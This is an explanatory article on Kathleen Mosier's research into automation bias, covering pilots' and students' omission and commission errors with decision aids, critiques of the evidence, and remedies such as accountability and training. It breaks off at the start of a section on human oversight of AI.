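# Kathleen Mosier on automation bias and human reliance on decision aids

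## Who is Kathleen Mosier, and what did she mean by automation bias?

Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. A pilot shows it by following an on-screen recommendation to shut down an engine without checking the engine's gauges, or by missing a failing engine because no alert came on. Kathleen L. Mosier, an American aviation psychologist, and Linda Skitka, a social psychologist, coined the term in the 1990s and then measured the habit in airline pilots and students. The idea comes from aviation, but writers on artificial intelligence now apply it to anyone who defers to an AI system.

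### Career

Kathleen Mosier worked as a TWA flight attendant before she studied pilots, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Fellow Profile*. The profile also lists master's degrees in English and psychology and a doctorate in industrial and organizational psychology, the study of people at work. An internship at NASA's Ames Research Center in California introduced her to human factors, the discipline that tries to fit machines and procedures to their users. She stayed at Ames as a senior research scientist and later became a professor at San Francisco State University. An undated biography, IETI's *Prof. Dr. Kathleen Mosier*, adds that she earned her doctorate at Berkeley and began her research on automation and decision making in 1990. More recently, she and Ute Fischer of the Georgia Institute of Technology have studied for NASA how astronauts and ground controllers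 can communicate when every message is delayed, and how the team changes when the crew gains more autonomy.

Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes four years of close collaboration between Mosier and a research group at the University of Illinois at Chicago. Mosier knew about flying and had access to pilots and simulators. Skitka came from social psychology and drew on its findings about how people save mental effort, defer to authority and work less hard when others share a task, treating reliance on a computer as another case of the same behaviour. Airline pilots are hard to recruit and simulators are expensive, but in the Illinois laboratory Skitka could put 80 undergraduates through a simplified flying task in a single experiment.

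### The glass cockpit

Mosier worried about a change in the pilot's job. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) traces this change from the early days of flight, when aircraft were unstable and pilots had to correct them constantly by hand. Pilots judged height, distance and weather by eye and by feel. Airmail pilots followed railroad tracks, and mail planes had one landing light slanted downward so that the pilot could see the rails at night. Pilots avoided cloud and complete darkness, where their senses were unreliable.

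Instruments gradually removed that limit. The artificial horizon showed pilots which way was up when their eyes and inner ear disagreed. Autopilots took over part of the physical work, and later generations of jets added radio navigation and malfunction alerts. The Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310 introduced the glass cockpit, in which computers integrate flight information and show it on electronic displays. These aircraft also had a flight management system, a computer that can store a programme for the whole flight from takeoff to landing. Mosier writes that modern pilots may spend little of their time looking out of the window or moving the controls, and most of it entering, comparing and updating information inside the cockpit.

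Mosier grants that the information on cockpit displays is precise and very reliable, and much better than eyesight in fog, but the displays are opaque. A simple screen can hide layers of data and several modes of operation, and the same entry can have different effects in different modes. Her best-known example is the Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew apparently intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the control unit was in another mode, where the setting "-33" commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft hit a mountain several miles short of the airport.

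Cockpit computers also began to issue instructions. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, describe Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 whose engine broke apart after takeoff from Singapore in 2010. The crew spent more than 90 minutes dealing with a large number of alerts and the actions they called for. The system often directed them to repeat steps they had already taken, while a fuel leak was putting the aircraft further out of balance. They found a workable plan only after they set the list of actions aside and asked what on the aircraft still worked. The case shows skilled people overcoming the tendency to follow a machine's directives, which Mosier had first tried to study in a simulator nearly two decades earlier.

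### The 1992 checklist experiment

Her early evidence came from research on checklists. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, had built two computerised versions in a NASA simulator and compared them with paper. In the manual version, the pilot touched each item on the screen and the system checked whether the step was actually complete. The automatic version scanned the aircraft and marked finished items green. It could sense about 70 percent of the items, so the pilot dealt only with the rest and with anything left undone. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, used the same simulated flights to study how the checklist affected the crews' decisions.

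On the telling flight, a departure from San Francisco, an engine fire warning came on shortly after takeoff and went out after nine seconds, with no high temperature or other sign of fire. Another aircraft radioed that it had hit birds. Both engines had lost power, but the right one was in far worse condition, with very little thrust, very low readings and an audible vibration. The electronic checklist pointed to the left engine, so a crew that followed it would shut down the better of its two engines.

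A later review reports that 75 percent of those with the electronic checklist followed the advice, compared with 25 percent of those with the paper checklist. These are percentages of crews, not pilots. *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications* (Segal, 1994), a study of video recordings from the same flights, reports that twenty-four pilots from one airline flew as twelve two-person crews, with only four crews using each type of checklist.

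| Checklist | Crews | Crews that shut down the left engine |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 4 | 1 |
| Electronic, both versions together | 8 | 5 |

The 25 percent is therefore a single crew. The 75 percent fits three of the four crews in one electronic group, which would leave two of four in the other. The combined rate for the two electronic groups is 62.5 percent. Differences of this size can easily arise by chance. Six of the twelve crews made the error, and if the type of checklist had no effect, one or none of those six would still be in the paper group about 27 percent of the time.

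Segal also objected that Mosier had not subjected the findings to rigorous statistical analysis, and that a single yes-or-no measure is a crude way to grade the handling of an emergency. One could argue that the best response to a bird strike just after takeoff is to land quickly, and five of the six fastest crews to return had electronic checklists. Every crew landed safely, and an experienced pilot who observed from the cockpit gave the automatic-checklist crews the highest marks for communication and decision making, 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.88 for paper and 3.83 for the manual version.

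The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than the percentages alone suggest. The crews' conversations are more interesting. Crews that left both engines running discussed more information about the state of the aircraft. (Segal found that the crews that shut one down did a larger share of their talking during the emergency, so if both analyses are right, the difference was in what the crews discussed, not how much they talked.) Mosier and her co-authors concluded that a checklist discourages information gathering when it encourages a crew to rely on the checklist for the state of the system instead of checking the system itself. They reached the same conclusion about crews who carried out the steps from memory. Later accounts tend to omit this second finding, but it matters because it shows that the hazard Mosier saw in 1992 was any procedure so automatic that people stop looking for information,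 whether or not a machine is involved.

### The 1996 definition

Four years later, Mosier and Skitka named the machine version of this hazard and offered a theory of it in a chapter titled "Human Decision Makers and Automated Decision Aids: Made for Each Other?" The chapter is about automated decision aids, which alert a person to an event, recommend an action, or do both. It defines automation bias as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ...". A heuristic is a quick rule of thumb that usually leads to a good enough judgment. On this view, relying on an aid can be sensible, because aids are generally accurate and someone who follows them will mostly be right. Errors occur when the aid is wrong or silent and the person has stopped collecting the information that would reveal the problem.

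Those occasions produce two kinds of error. An omission error is a failure to respond to a problem because the automation did not report it. For example, an engine's oil pressure may be falling while the Engine Indicating and Crew-Alerting System (EICAS), which displays engine states and faults, shows no message. A crew that waits for the message and never reads the pressure gauge has made an omission error. A commission error is following a wrong automated directive, either without checking it or despite contrary evidence. The standard example is the 1992 crews that followed the checklist and shut down the left engine while the right engine was shaking and barely producing thrust.

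The definition of a commission error covers two different states of mind. A pilot may follow the computer without looking at the gauges, or may look, see that they contradict the computer, and believe the computer anyway. Strictly speaking, only the first pilot has replaced a search for information with a shortcut, because the second searched and then disregarded the result. An observer who sees only the wrong button pressed cannot tell which happened, and a remedy that works for one pilot, such as a reminder to check, might do nothing for the other.

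Mosier and Skitka proposed three causes, all familiar to social psychologists. The simplest is that people avoid mental work when they can, and reading one message is less work than comparing six instruments. This explains well why some pilots never check the instruments. In a later study of two-person crews, Skitka, Mosier and their co-authors described a general human tendency to take "the road of least cognitive effort".

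Authority better explains why a pilot might check the gauges and then side with the computer. People defer to those they think are better informed, sometimes against what they can see for themselves, and they can come to treat a computer that is nearly always right as an expert. The remaining cause is diffusion of responsibility. People often work less hard when others share the task, since each can assume that somebody else is doing it. A pilot who comes to see the computer as a crew member responsible for watching the engines may watch them less. Skitka asked students after a simulated flight whether the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges.

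The chapter offered these three explanations as hypotheses, which can operate together, and later experiments revisited them. Philosophers still divide along similar lines. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses a "cognitive heuristic account" and an "overtrust account". Mosier and Skitka's definition fits the first, although their explanation based on authority is closer to the second.

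### Complacency, and bias in the machine

Automation bias overlaps with an older term, complacency, which in research on automation means monitoring an automated system poorly because the operator assumes it is working. Automation bias is instead about how people make decisions. Commission errors show the difference most clearly. The crew with the electronic checklist was fully alert during an emergency and acted on what the screen showed, so their error was not a lapse of monitoring in the usual sense.

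Omission errors are harder to separate from complacency, because a pilot who misses an unannounced fault looks much like a pilot who was not paying attention. Skitka's group addressed this by giving students the same events with and without an automated aid, and concluded in *Automation* that the bias does not come from a general tendency toward complacency. The comparison rules out the possibility that people would have missed the events anyway. It is weaker evidence against complacency in the narrower sense used here, since poor monitoring of an automated system can only occur where there is one. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey note that researchers had typically treated the two subjects separately, and propose a single model based on attention. As they read the evidence, complacency appears when manual tasks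 compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, and it affects experts as well as novices. Complacency and automation bias probably overlap in omission errors but not in commission errors.

The word "bias" also causes confusion now that people speak of biased algorithms. An algorithm is biased when its outputs are systematically skewed, for instance against one group of loan applicants. Automation bias is a person's tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term this way for people using AI. Even an unbiased lending model will make some mistakes, and a loan officer who has stopped reading the files will pass them on.

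## How often did pilots and students make these errors, and why?

Mosier and Skitka's 1996 chapter defined omission and commission errors but didn't establish how common they were. Their experiments over the next few years measured how often the errors occurred, first among airline pilots and then among students. The results also cast doubt on the simplest explanation, that people trust computers too much.

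### Airline pilots

In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and two co-authors published an experiment with about two dozen airline pilots who flew glass-cockpit aircraft. Each pilot flew alone in a NASA simulator, and on some flights the automation failed without any alert. For example, the computer incorrectly loaded a new altitude clearance from air traffic control, a mistake the pilot could catch by comparing the clearance with the display. Overall, the pilots missed about 55 percent of these failures.

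The only opportunity for a commission error came when the EICAS display showed an engine fire warning while every other indicator in the cockpit showed a normal engine. Mosier and colleagues recalled in 2017 that all of the pilots shut the engine down. Yet at debriefing the pilots said that an EICAS message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

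Their memories may explain why they saw no contradiction. When they described the decision afterwards, 67 percent remembered at least one other sign of fire that the simulator had not shown. Mosier called this phantom memory.

She had also told some of the pilots that they would be accountable for their performance and would have to explain or justify it. This made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever their instructions, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Mosier found this link only when she went back over the data, and it does not show that feeling accountable caused the difference. Conscientious pilots may both check more and feel more accountable.

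No group of pilots flew the same flights without the automation, so the error rates can't tell us how many of the problems a busy pilot flying alone would have missed anyway. The 100 percent rate for commission errors comes from a single event, a fire warning, which is unusual advice because ignoring a real one can be disastrous. Mosier and colleagues point out that airlines or regulators sometimes require crews to prioritize automated warnings, such as those about terrain or other aircraft, over other information. Pilots with that training might obey a fire warning more readily than, for example, a suggested route.

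### Students with and without an aid

The Illinois experiment included the comparison that the pilot study lacked. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published it in 1999, and Skitka describes it in detail in her final report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. Their main job was to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. A gauge went back to normal after ten seconds, so a student who looked too late missed the event. There were 100 events in all.

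Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. It missed six events and gave a wrong directive on six others. The experimenters had warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and map were always accurate, so the students knew to believe a gauge over the aid if the two disagreed.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Only one student followed none, and 23 percent followed all six.

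Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) argued that the disparity should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. But the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it. The table splits these totals by type of event.

| Type of event | Number | Correct with aid | Correct without aid | Effect of aid |
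|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave correct advice | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| Aid missed the event | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| Aid gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 | about −3.9 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

The "about 6" comes from subtracting the other two figures from the total for unaided students, since Skitka does not report it directly. Her scoring apparently gave these students full marks on the six events because they had no wrong directive to follow. They were right on only about 82 percent of ordinary events, so the totals may understate the benefit of the aid. For the unannounced events, she counted pressing any button, even the wrong one, as noticing the event.

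The same means allow a rough estimate of how unreliable the aid could become before students would do better without it. (This is the author's own arithmetic, not Skitka's.) On the 88 events with correct advice, the aid raised accuracy from about 82 to 94 percent, a gain of 12.7 percentage points. On the events it missed, it lowered accuracy from 97 to 59 percent, a loss of 37.7 points. Suppose that missed events are the only failures, that they make up a share *p* of all events, and that people behave as they did in the experiment. The aid then helps overall as long as

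12.7 × (1 − *p*) > 37.7 × *p*,

which is true when *p* is below about 25 percent. If wrong directives are as common as missed events, the break-even point falls to about 20 percent. The aid in the experiment failed on 12 percent of events.

In practice, students would probably behave differently with a worse aid. Mosier and colleagues review research finding that people generally adjust their trust to an aid's performance. In simulated drone flights, for instance, people whose aid often missed failures watched the gauges more closely and neglected other tasks. Students with a worse aid might therefore have caught more of its failures, so the true break-even point could be higher.

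The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious. In the experiment, the aid prevented about 11 errors per student and caused about 6. If the errors it caused had been more than about 1.8 times as serious as those it prevented, it would have done more harm than good. In a cockpit, the difference could easily be that large, because shutting down a good engine is far worse than acknowledging a map marker late.

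Why did the students rely on the aid so much? They did not overrate it. It detected 94 percent of events, but their average estimate was 81 percent. Those who thought it gave more wrong directives made fewer errors of both kinds, with correlations of −0.35 for omissions and −0.44 for commissions. (One sentence in Skitka's text has this relationship backwards. The text also gives 65 percent accuracy on the unannounced events, where the means imply 59. Students followed about 65 percent of the wrong directives, so she may have confused the two figures.)

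Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and map tended to make more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. This fits the idea that people work less hard when they share a task, although students who had followed the aid might also have described their behaviour this way afterwards. There is less support for the idea that people rely on an aid to save effort, because students with the aid found the task just as difficult as those without it, reported trying just as hard, and were no better at tracking the target.

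It is harder to tell from this experiment how often professionals would make such errors, because the students were earning course credit, had practised for ten minutes and faced no danger. They missed 41 percent of the unannounced events and the pilots missed about 55 percent, but the pilots had a different task, which may have been harder.

### Failing to look, or disbelieving the gauges?

Skitka uses "short-circuited analysis" for when people obey a wrong directive without checking it, and "discounting" for when they check but still side with the computer. To tell the two apart, she gave people both the computer's directive and the gauge readings in writing, so they had nothing to look up. If they still favoured the computer, they must have been discounting the gauges.

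In one study, 70 students imagined being pilots who hear a bang and smell smoke. The computer reports a fire in engine 1, but the gauges indicate that engine 2 is failing, a dilemma modelled on the 1992 checklist experiment. Each student chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story. Across the versions, the computer and the gauges were each correct 90, 80 or 50 percent of the time, and the nearest airport was close or far away.

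Skitka scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, almost exactly neutral. Most students chose whichever source was more reliable, and they split about evenly when the two were equal. But individual scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, so some people leaned towards the gauges and others towards the computer.

Two more studies gave similar averages. In one, 69 students imagined driving a car whose computer and gauges disagreed about whether the engine was overheating, and the average was −0.01. In the other, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear reactor, and the average was 0.04. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they fail to check other sources. She found this encouraging because designers can make gauges more noticeable, while an ingrained tendency to discount them would be very hard to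 correct.

In the car and reactor studies, one source recommended action and the other implied that nothing was wrong. Students tended to follow the source that recommended action, even if it was less reliable. They were more willing to stop the car in a safe neighbourhood than in a dangerous one, and more willing to shut down the reactor if a leak could harm people nearby.

This suggests another explanation for commission errors, because automated directives are usually instructions to act. It could partly explain the pilots' response to the false fire warning, since doing nothing might have seemed riskier. It cannot explain every error by the students in the flight task, because some wrong directives named one button when the gauges indicated another, so the student had to act either way.

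The scenario studies are good evidence that people have no general preference for computers when they can compare the sources calmly, but weaker evidence about what happens in flight. The students read a plain statement of what the gauges showed and an exact figure for their reliability, so they did not have to find a gauge and could not misread one. A pilot has to find the gauge, read it and judge how far to trust it while flying the aircraft.

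### Phantom memory and "looking but not seeing"

Phantom memory is hard to explain if pilots deliberately discounted the engine gauges. A pilot who read the gauges and chose to overrule them would probably remember that they showed no fire, but most pilots falsely remembered signs that supported the warning. Mosier later found the same false memories in two-person crews. Mosier and colleagues note that two of those crews left the engine running, and both correctly reported no other sign of fire.

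The other pilots may have looked and seen what the warning led them to expect, or they may have filled in the missing signs later to make sense of their decision. Their recollections cannot show whether they looked. That would require a record of what people check at the time.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. Some worked without help, and others had an aid that diagnosed faults. Most readings stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, and then appeared for ten seconds, so the researchers knew which ones each student had opened. After a long run of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one.

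Eighteen students followed the wrong diagnosis, although 93 percent of those working without an aid identified the same fault correctly. Seven of the 18 had not opened all the readings they needed, which fits Skitka's explanation. The other 11 had opened every one, so the evidence against the diagnosis had been on their screens.

Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it kept their usual pace. This suggests that the students who missed it checked the readings without taking them in, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing." The timing alone does not prove this, because someone who notices a conflict and quickly sides with the computer would not slow down either. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 88 students and questioned them about the readings immediately after the error. They concluded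 that commission errors can come from incomplete checking, inattentive checking, or actively discounting contrary evidence.

Skitka's two explanations, failing to look and discounting, therefore left out a third, which is looking without seeing. How common each cause is probably varies with the task. In earlier experiments with the same kind of simulation, few of the people who had checked everything made the error. Some evidence suggests that professionals also look without seeing. Mosier and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which pilots looked directly at the display of the autopilot's mode but often failed to grasp that the mode had changed.

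### Attention or decision?

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey gave attention the central role. They argued that people withdraw attention from information that the automation seems to be handling, which can lead to both omission and commission errors. Mosier describes automation bias as a flawed decision process, in which a person decides to delegate a task to the computer or follow its advice. The 2012 results fit the attention account well, because most of the students who made the error had gone through the steps of checking. The students in Skitka's experiment who felt they had handed responsibility to the aid are closer to Mosier's description.

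The two accounts are partly compatible, because a person can decide to rely on an aid and then pay less attention as a result. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, cite an argument that busy operators know an aid is imperfect but depend on it to save mental capacity for other work. That would explain how Skitka's students could underrate their aid and still follow it.

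Inattention does not fully explain even omission errors, the kind that look most like lapses. Alberdi and colleagues studied specialists who read breast X-rays with software that marks suspicious areas. Some made more errors on some cases with the software than without it, even though users reported mistrusting it. The researchers suggest that a reader may notice a mildly suspicious area, wait to see whether the software marks it, and dismiss it when no mark appears. Working alone, the same reader might have called the patient back for more tests. Such a reader has looked carefully but requires stronger evidence to act when using the software.

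Mosier and colleagues explain that the remedy depends on the cause of the errors. If errors come from lapses of attention, designers should improve monitoring or draw the operator's attention to what the automation is doing. If they come from poor decisions, training and design should improve how people use the information they have. A reminder to check would not have helped the 11 students in the life-support experiment who had already opened every reading.

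## Do accountability, a second crew member, training or expertise prevent the errors?

Each explanation for automation bias suggests a remedy. If people hand part of their responsibility to the computer, an experimenter can hold them accountable for the result. If they fail to check, someone can remind them, or a second person can check too. Mosier and Skitka tested all of these remedies, and most worked less well than one would expect. Mosier came to argue that pilots need a different way of thinking as well as more care.

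### Accountability

*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) reviews earlier research in which accountability improved judgment. In one experiment by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, people who expected to justify themselves gave less weight to the first information they received. Accountability might also help in cockpits, where an automated alert is often the first sign of trouble.

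Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, reported that people who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance showed less of the bias. These people may have been more careful to begin with. An experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000 avoided this problem because the experimenters chose which students to hold accountable. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors.

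The instruction had less effect on professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had found in *Automation Bias* that it made no significant difference to airline pilots, although pilots who felt accountable made fewer errors. One possible reason is that pilots already expect to answer for their flying, so an experimenter's reminder adds little, whereas a student earning course credit has much less at stake until told there will be an interview. The experiment also had only about two dozen pilots, so it could have missed a small or moderate effect.

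Later evidence also comes mostly from students. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) gave 52 undergraduates a simulated combat task in which an aid helped them identify targets. Students whose aid was right 60 percent of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80 percent, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

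Wilkins found only these two published studies of accountability in people working with automation. That count omits the 1998 experiment with pilots. Most experiments are short, so nobody knew how long the effect lasts. Wilkins also cites a review by Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock, which concluded that accountability helps most when people learn of it before they decide and do not know who will judge them. An airline pilot usually knows who the judge will be, and may know which answer that person prefers.

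### A second person, a prompt and three kinds of training

Airliners carry two pilots partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. Skitka tested whether a second person reduces automation bias, using 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in 48 pairs. They flew four flights of the simulated task described earlier, with an aid that missed six events and gave six wrong directives. In each pair, one student flew and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch the gauges and map while solving 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's navigation and radio work.

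On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives. Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure. This is surprising, because the students missed about 31 percent of events, and two people missing events independently at that rate would both miss the same one only about 10 percent of the time. An experiment of this size should have detected such a large improvement.

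The two students were evidently not independent, since both had the same aid and each could assume that the other was watching the gauges. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people detecting brief flashes on a screen in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. The arithmetic must also have taken up much of the co-pilots' attention. The result shows that adding a second person is not enough, but a well-trained second pilot could still help, because airline crews, unlike these students, train to cross-check each other.

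Skitka also varied the students' instructions. Besides the usual warning that the aid could be wrong, one group was told they *could* check its directives, and another that they *must*. A third group was also told they must check, and was taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The table gives the average number of wrong directives each group followed, counting a pair as one crew.

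| Training | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal: "can verify" | 3.84 | 1.61 |
| Order: "must verify" | 3.31 | 2.12 |
| Teaching about the two errors | 2.59 | 1.72 |

Teaching students about the errors cut commission errors by about a third compared with normal training, though these students still followed 43 percent of the wrong directives. Ordering students to verify directives made no significant difference compared with normal training. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive, which had no significant effect either. Because the prompt appeared beside right and wrong directives alike, it didn't help students tell them apart, and they could easily learn to ignore it.

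The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Skitka reports an F value of 12.80 for the effect of training, where F compares the differences between groups with the variation inside them. Recalculating it from the averages and standard deviations in the table, with 32 crews in each group, gives about 3.8. The printed figure may be an intermediate step in the calculation, which comes out at about 12.6. An F of 3.8 would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time, so the teaching probably helped compared with normal training. Skitka also concluded that it worked better than the order to verify, but the gap between 2.59 and 3.31 is too small to establish that.

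None of the training reduced omission errors. This makes sense, because a directive on the screen is itself a cue to check something, but an event that the aid misses comes with no cue. To catch it, a student has to keep looking at the gauges for the whole flight. A 1998 conference abstract reports the opposite result, that omissions fell and commissions did not change. This is probably a mistake, since Skitka's full report gives the numbers for commission errors, and *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000), the journal version, reports the same result as the full report.

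### Professional crews

In 2000 Skitka told Aviation Today that there were no quick and easy answers, but that the most immediate step was to point out the potential errors during training. Mosier et al. (2001), in *Aircrews and automation bias*, then tested training about automation bias and prompts to verify on professional two-pilot crews. Neither had any effect, and the crews still made the errors.

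The study did not show how much a second pilot helps. Skitka explains that it had no group of pilots flying alone, so the researchers had to compare the crews with single pilots from earlier work. If a second pilot prevented, say, a fifth of the errors, a comparison between separate experiments could easily miss the difference.

The best predictors of a crew's performance were how important the event was and how well the crew had done on a control flight. Some crews were consistently better than others at catching problems. This may be because some people are naturally more vigilant, a possibility Skitka had raised with Aviation Today, but it could equally reflect habits the crews had learned elsewhere.

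The two crews that left the engine running after the false fire warning may have avoided the error because they noticed that nothing else indicated a fire. Their decision may also have shaped what they remembered, because a crew that kept its engine running had no need to remember evidence for shutting it down.

### Why expertise may not help

The pilots in these experiments were experts, yet they made the same kinds of error as undergraduates. Mosier's pilot studies did not compare automated help with manual work, but Mosier and colleagues, in their 2017 report for NASA, cite supporting experiments that did. Pilots were less likely to detect engine malfunctions, and air traffic controllers less likely to detect conflicts between aircraft, when they had automated help than when they did the job manually. Mosier and colleagues also describe a study of a flight-planning tool, in which pilots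 tended to favour a route the computer suggested early on, even when its limited model of the situation had produced a poor recommendation.

Mosier's explanation draws on the psychologist Kenneth Hammond, who distinguished two standards for a good judgment. A judgment has correspondence if it matches the facts, as when a pilot judges the approach by eye and touches down in the right place. It has coherence if it is consistent with all the available information, as when a pilot makes sure that the selected mode, the rate of descent, the altitude and the flight plan all fit together. A judgment can meet one standard but not the other, because a careless pilot may be right by luck and perfect reasoning from a faulty sensor may give a wrong answer.

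Experience especially helps people achieve correspondence. A pilot who has made thousands of landings can see at a glance that an approach is too steep. Mosier argued in her 2009 article on coherence that this skill suited early aviation, when pilots relied on informative but uncertain outside cues. She calls the modern cockpit a hybrid ecology because it combines those cues with computed data that follow fixed rules. In the electronic part, pilots have to achieve correspondence through coherence. They establish where the aircraft is and what it will do next by analyzing whether the data agree.

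The 1992 Strasbourg crash, in which the crew apparently confused a descent angle of 3.3 degrees with a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, shows the difference. At a ground speed of 150 knots, an aircraft covers about 15,200 feet per minute, so a 3.3-degree descent means losing

15,200 × tan 3.3° ≈ 880 feet per minute.

The aircraft was therefore set to descend nearly four times as fast as the crew presumably intended. A pilot who recognised the familiar digits would see nothing wrong without comparing the number with the mode, or the actual rate of descent with the planned one. In daylight and clear air, a trained pilot might have noticed the error anyway by looking outside, so the hazard is greatest when nothing outside is visible.

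### Diagnosis under time pressure

Mosier, Sethi and colleagues (2007), in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, examined how well pilots achieve coherence. They gave 93 regional airline pilots six scenarios, and the pilots looked up information until they could diagnose the problem and decide what to do. Under time pressure, the pilots looked up much less information and made much less accurate diagnoses. The effect was worse when some of the information conflicted with the rest, which is when a thorough search matters most.

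The pilots' confidence did not indicate whether they were right. Those who looked up less information were more confident, perhaps because they stopped before finding conflicting information. This is a problem for any safeguard that relies on pilots to check when they feel unsure.

Mosier and her co-authors also varied whether the initial information came from automation or from another source, and were surprised to find that this made no difference. If pilots deferred to computers in particular, they should have searched less for further information after an automated message. The result agrees with Skitka's scenario studies, in which students showed no general preference for the computer, and with the 1992 finding that crews working from memory also gathered too little information. It suggests that part of what Mosier calls automation bias is a broader tendency to settle on an early explanation.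 Automation may make this worse in practice simply because its messages are often the first and most noticeable information available.

Given these findings, Mosier partly disagrees with researchers in naturalistic decision making, the study of how experienced people make decisions in real work. They have found that experts such as fire commanders often recognise a situation as familiar and act on the first workable plan, without comparing alternatives. They generally regard this as a strength. Mosier agrees when the cues come from the physical world, but not when opaque displays can hide important information. In 2017 Mosier and colleagues warned that graphic displays can create the false expectation that pilots can manage an electronic cockpit by intuition alone.

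A defender of intuition could reply that pilots in an emergency may have no time for anything else. The 2007 study shows that pilots under time pressure miss information they need, but also that the analysis Mosier recommends is hard to do in those conditions. She and her co-authors concluded that airlines should train pilots to diagnose problems thoroughly as a standard procedure, and that designers should make this easier. They did not test whether such training works.

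The disagreement is smaller in practice than in theory, because Mosier does not want pilots to analyse everything. The 2017 report recommends pictures and symbols when a pilot must understand something quickly, and text and numbers only when there is time to work through them. On that view, a designer should decide which kind of thinking a task needs and then build a display that prompts it.

### The safeguards proposed in 2017

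Mosier and colleagues recommend several other safeguards in the same report, but the evidence for them varies widely. They present accountability as an effective remedy, citing the pilots who felt accountable and checked more. They do not mention there that telling pilots they were accountable had made no significant difference.

They also describe required verification as effective, citing three studies, one of them the 2000 accountability experiment. In Skitka's crew experiment, however, students ordered to verify did not do significantly better. The findings may differ because "required" can mean different things. Students in Skitka's task could obey the aid's directive without checking it, whereas a designer could build a system that refuses to act until the operator has opened the relevant readings. Even that would not help people who look at the readings without taking them in. Mosier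 and colleagues recognise this problem and ask for safeguards that make pilots understand important information as well as look at it, but they do not name a tested way to do so.

Another recommendation is transparency, meaning that a system should show how it reached its advice. Researchers have tested this mostly by measuring trust. In one study the report describes, pilots used an emergency landing planner to divert to other airports, and trusted it most when it explained the logic of its recommendations. But more trust is not obviously an improvement when the worry is that people check too little. In another study, giving pilots a rationale changed how much they trusted the system but not how good their decisions were. Explanations also take time to read, which is a drawback in an emergency.

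Changing how displays attract attention has produced clearer but mixed results. Pilots noticed unexpected mode changes better through touch than through a visual signal, which is relevant to accidents like the one at Strasbourg. But moving a monitored display closer to the centre of people's view did not eliminate errors from complacency.

Mosier and colleagues also propose that automation focus on gathering and combining information, and that it give reasons the pilot can trace when it recommends an action. They cite research suggesting that this kind of support improves pilots' awareness of the situation most. They add that pilots should be able to change how much the automation does, and that the automation should adjust to circumstances, for instance by holding back irrelevant messages when the crew is busy. The case for these last two proposals rests mainly on arguments about workload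 and keeping the pilot involved, not on counts of omission and commission errors.

Holding back messages might have helped the Qantas crew in 2010, but a crew that has learned to wait for an alert may take silence to mean that nothing is wrong, a risk evident in Mosier's experiments. Some alerting systems already suppress even engine-failure warnings during critical phases of flight to avoid distracting the pilots.

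## What does this research show about human oversight of AI?

Human oversight means that a person monitors an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. Mosier's experiments bear on whether that person will notice when the system is wrong, but mostly other people have applied them to present-day AI. Her own views on more capable machines appear in the 2017 report for NASA, which is about autonomous systems in the cockpit and predates the wide use of chatbots.

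### Automation as a member of the crew

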